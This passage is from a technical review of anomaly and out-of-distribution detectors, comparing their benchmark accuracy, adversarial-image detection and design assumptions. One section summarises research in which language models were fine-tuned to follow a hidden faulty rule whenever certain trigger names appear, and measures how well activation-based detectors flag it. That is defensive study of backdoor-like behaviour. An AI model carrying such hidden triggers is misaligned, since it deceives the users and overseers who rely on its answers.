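Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added a second type of Transformer. ASH and ReAct, the best two on the ResNet, did much worse on both Transformers. The Transformers had no clear advantage in detection, even though they classified about 81% of normal images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because most detectors were designed for convolutional networks.

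The same detector can also work well on one convolutional network and fail on another. In tests by Seleznova and colleagues, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ReAct had an average AUROC of 81.29% on a pretrained ResNet and 20.95%, far below chance, on a ResNet without pretraining. In OpenOOD, ReAct scored 80.39% on a third ResNet, also without pretraining, so the lack of pretraining alone can't explain the failure. The software or the settings may have contributed.

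The same tests include several detectors based on principal components. The best of these on the pretrained CIFAR-100 network was CoRP, a kernel PCA method that transforms the activations with a fixed non-linear function before applying PCA. Its average AUROC was 95.38%, compared with 94.01% for GradPCA and 92.89% for GradOrth, which both use gradients instead of activations.

### Harmless changes to normal images

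If a classifier is trained to recognize dogs, a detector should accept a blurred photograph of a dog as normal. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding corrupted images, drawings and other new versions of the known classes to the normal data, a setting they call full-spectrum detection. On ImageNet, this lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors by more than ten percentage points.

| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
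|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 76.02% | 60.79% | 85.23% | 72.32% |
| GradNorm | 72.96% | 62.70% | 90.25% | 83.49% |

GradNorm was worse than softmax on ordinary near-OOD images but slightly better in the full-spectrum test. The choice of detector can therefore depend on how much normal inputs vary in use. Hsu and colleagues treated some of this variation as abnormal in their tests on sketches, where they counted unfamiliar drawings of known classes as OOD.

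*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on industrial photographs of pills and metal nuts with coloured artefacts. Some artefacts were similar in colour to the part of the picture that the classifier relies on, such as red marks on the pills, and others had a contrasting colour. Surprisingly, the similar artefacts were usually easier to detect.

Gram matrices, GradNorm, ODIN and ViM, each tested on two networks, had a higher AUROC for the similar colour in 15 of 16 comparisons. Many of the differences were only one or two percentage points, but the largest were over 13. The AUROCs themselves varied even more, with ViM's ranging from 42.47% to 83.21% depending on the network, object and colour.

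### Combining layers to detect adversarial images

OpenOOD's main tests contain no adversarial images. Raghuram and colleagues compared several detectors on such images, including their own, called JTLA. It looks for layers where an input's closest neighbours belong to the wrong classes:

1. In each layer, JTLA finds the input's k nearest neighbours among labelled normal inputs and counts how many belong to each class.
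2. It compares these counts with the usual mix for the predicted class, using T = Σᵢ kᵢ log(kᵢ/(kπᵢ)), where kᵢ is the number of neighbours from class i and πᵢ is that class's usual share.
3. It converts T into a p-value, the share of normal inputs of the predicted class with a value at least as large.
4. It combines the p-values from all the layers, and optionally from pairs of layers.

Suppose k = 10 and the neighbours of images classified as cats are usually 90% cats and 10% dogs. An image whose neighbours are nine cats and one dog has T = 0. If the neighbours are four cats and six dogs, T = 4 log(4/9) + 6 log 6 = 7.51.

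Converting to p-values puts all the layers on the same scale, so a layer where T is usually large doesn't dominate. JTLA can combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds their logarithms. This method assumes that the p-values are independent, which is unlikely because each layer computes its output from the one before. Raghuram and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe another method for dependent p-values.

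To detect adversarial images, JTLA repeats the calculation for every other class. If an attack makes the network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat, the photograph should look unusual for a cat but fairly typical for a dog. JTLA therefore divides the highest combined p-value among the other classes by the combined p-value for the predicted class, and uses the logarithm of the result as its score. If these p-values are 0.4 and 0.001, the score is log 400, or 5.99. For OOD detection, JTLA uses only the predicted class, because an OOD image belongs to none of the classes the network knows.

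Raghuram and colleagues tested JTLA against five other detectors on CIFAR-10, house numbers and handwritten digits. They compared the detectors on average precision, which summarises the precision-recall curve, and on the part of the ROC curve with few false alarms, because the full AUROC can look too good when abnormal inputs are rare. JTLA did best in almost all the adversarial tests, even though two of the other detectors had been trained on adversarial images. Of those two, the Mahalanobis distance did well in some tests and badly in others, while the second detector did badly in nearly all of them.

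On OOD images, JTLA beat the two unsupervised detectors it was compared with, but it did not beat the Mahalanobis detector, which had been trained on OOD images. In the CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 test, those training images came from different classes than the test images, so the Mahalanobis detector had not simply learned to recognise the test classes.

Inputs optimised against a particular detector can be harder for it to detect. None of the five detectors compared with JTLA uses gradient sizes, singular values or counts of active neurons, so these tests don't show how detectors that use them would compare on adversarial images.

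### Activations and attributions in quirky language models

Zhou and colleagues compared AbnorDetector with GradSafe on language models, but the comparison was uneven because only AbnorDetector had been trained on the attacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) compared different kinds of detector, all given the same normal examples and no labelled anomalies.

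They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from a "Bob-like" group. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and text sentiment. The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. In the test, they saw hard questions with 12 new names from each group and had to flag the Bob prompts without flagging the Alice prompts.

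Some detectors used the model's activations. Others used attributions, which estimate how much each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) affects the choice between "yes" and "no". One version estimates what would happen if the head's activations took their average values instead. It avoids rerunning the model for every head by using a gradient:

estimated change ≈ (average activation − current activation) × gradient.

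If an activation is 3, its average is 1 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change is −1.

Each set of features was scored with two methods, the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours. The table gives average AUROC over the tasks.

| Features and score | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
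|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Attributions, Mahalanobis distance | 82.7% | 63.9% |
| Attributions, local outlier factor | 85.0% | 73.0% |

Attributions did slightly better than activations on Mistral and worse on Llama. Johnston and colleagues also found cases where activations did no better than chance but attributions did modestly better. The reverse was much less common. This suggests that attributions contain some information that activations don't, but simply joining the two sets of features did not improve detection.

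Detection depended more on the task than on the type of feature. On Llama, the detectors averaged between 89% and 97% on each of the five arithmetic tasks, but only 49.4% on populations and 52.8% on sentiment. Llama had learned both behaviours on the last two tasks, so there was something to detect. On Mistral, the detectors averaged 90.9% on populations.

The detectors may also have recognised something other than faulty reasoning. In an earlier version of the test with only one name per group, detection was easier on nearly every task, probably because a detector could recognise the name. In the newer version, most detectors did about as well or slightly better on questions where the faulty rule gave the correct answer. For example, the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 82.8% on those questions and 79.0% on the others. The detectors were therefore responding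 to the Bob-like context, whether or not it led to a wrong answer.

One score counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active for an input but were never active in the normal examples. If features 1, 2 and 3 were active in the normal examples and a new input activates 2, 3, 7 and 9, the score is 2, because only 7 and 9 are new. On Llama, this count had an average AUROC of 73.7%, almost the same as the 74.1% for the Mahalanobis distance on activations.

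The two methods also succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers, with a correlation of 0.99. Johnston and colleagues take this as a sign that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions. However, each point in the correlation is a detector's result on a whole task, so two detectors could score similarly while flagging different prompts. The result also doesn't apply to AbnorDetector's counts, which ignore whether the active neurons are new.

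Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may work as weak detectors where mistakes would not do much harm. They describe their experiments as exploratory because the tasks and the triggers for faulty behaviour were simple.

### Requirements and direction of change

Accuracy is only one reason to choose a detector. The table compares what some of the main detectors need and the difference between normal and abnormal inputs that each one relies on. All of them also need normal inputs to set a threshold.

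| Detector | Computation for each input | Normal data | Labelled anomalies | Expected sign of an abnormal input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary patterns | Forward pass | Patterns for each class | No | Pattern far from the stored ones |
| NAC-UE | Forward and backward pass | Histograms of neuron states | For tuning | Rarer neuron states |
| AbnorDetector | Forward pass | Labelled prompts | Yes | Learned from examples |
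| ODIN | Two forward passes, one backward | None | For tuning, in the original | Lower confidence after the step |
| GAIA-Z | Forward and backward pass | None | No | Fewer zero gradients |
| GradNorm | Forward pass is enough | None | No | Smaller gradient |
| Confounding labels | Forward and backward pass | Labelled images | Yes | Larger gradient |
| GradSafe | Forward and backward pass | Two safe prompts | Two unsafe prompts | Gradient closer to the unsafe reference |
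| RankFeat | Forward pass, top singular part, later layers again | None | No | Lower score after the removal |
| Gram matrices | Forward pass | Ranges for each class | No | Entries outside the ranges |
| ViM | Forward pass | Main directions of the features | No | Long residual relative to the logits |
| GradPCA, final layer | Forward pass is enough | Class averages | No | Smaller share in the main directions |
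| JTLA | Forward pass, neighbour search | Layer outputs with labels | No | Neighbours from unexpected classes |
| EigenTrack | Forward pass for each token | Labelled responses | Yes | Learned from examples |

The number of passes is only a rough guide to how long a detector takes to run. Zhang and colleagues timed detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet pictures and found that some took orders of magnitude longer than others. Nearest-neighbour methods need no backward pass, but they can still be slow because they search through stored features. They also need a lot of storage, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the stored features could expose the training data to privacy attacks.

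The last column gives an assumption about the network, which can be wrong. Reversing RankFeat's score would raise its AUROC on far-OOD images with ImageNet-200 from 38.22% to 61.78%, but an engineer without OOD examples couldn't know to reverse it.

### Activation norms and top singular values

GradNorm relies on normal images having larger activations, while RankFeat relies on OOD images having a larger top singular value. This apparent conflict may come partly from the difference between plain sums and sums of squares.

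The two measurements also come from different points in the network. RankFeat uses the feature map from one of the last two blocks, which still has a separate activation for every position. GradNorm uses the penultimate layer, where global pooling has replaced each channel with its average. If no activation is negative, the sum of these averages is the sum of the final feature map divided by the number of positions. This sum doesn't depend on where the channels respond, whereas RankFeat's singular values depend on whether the channels respond at the same positions.

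An invented example with two channels and two positions shows how both findings can be true:

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum of channel averages | Top singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| OOD | 1.8, 0 | 1.8, 0 | 1.8 | 2.55 |

The normal image has larger activations, but its two channels respond at different positions, so the total splits evenly between two singular values. In the OOD image, both channels respond at the same position, so one singular value makes up the whole total.

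Position can't be the whole explanation. In this example the second singular value is 2 for the normal image and 0 for the OOD one, but Song and colleagues found that the remaining singular values were about the same size for both kinds of image. Real OOD images would therefore also need more uneven activations than normal ones. Measuring the plain sum, the sum of squares and the singular values for the same images would show whether they do.
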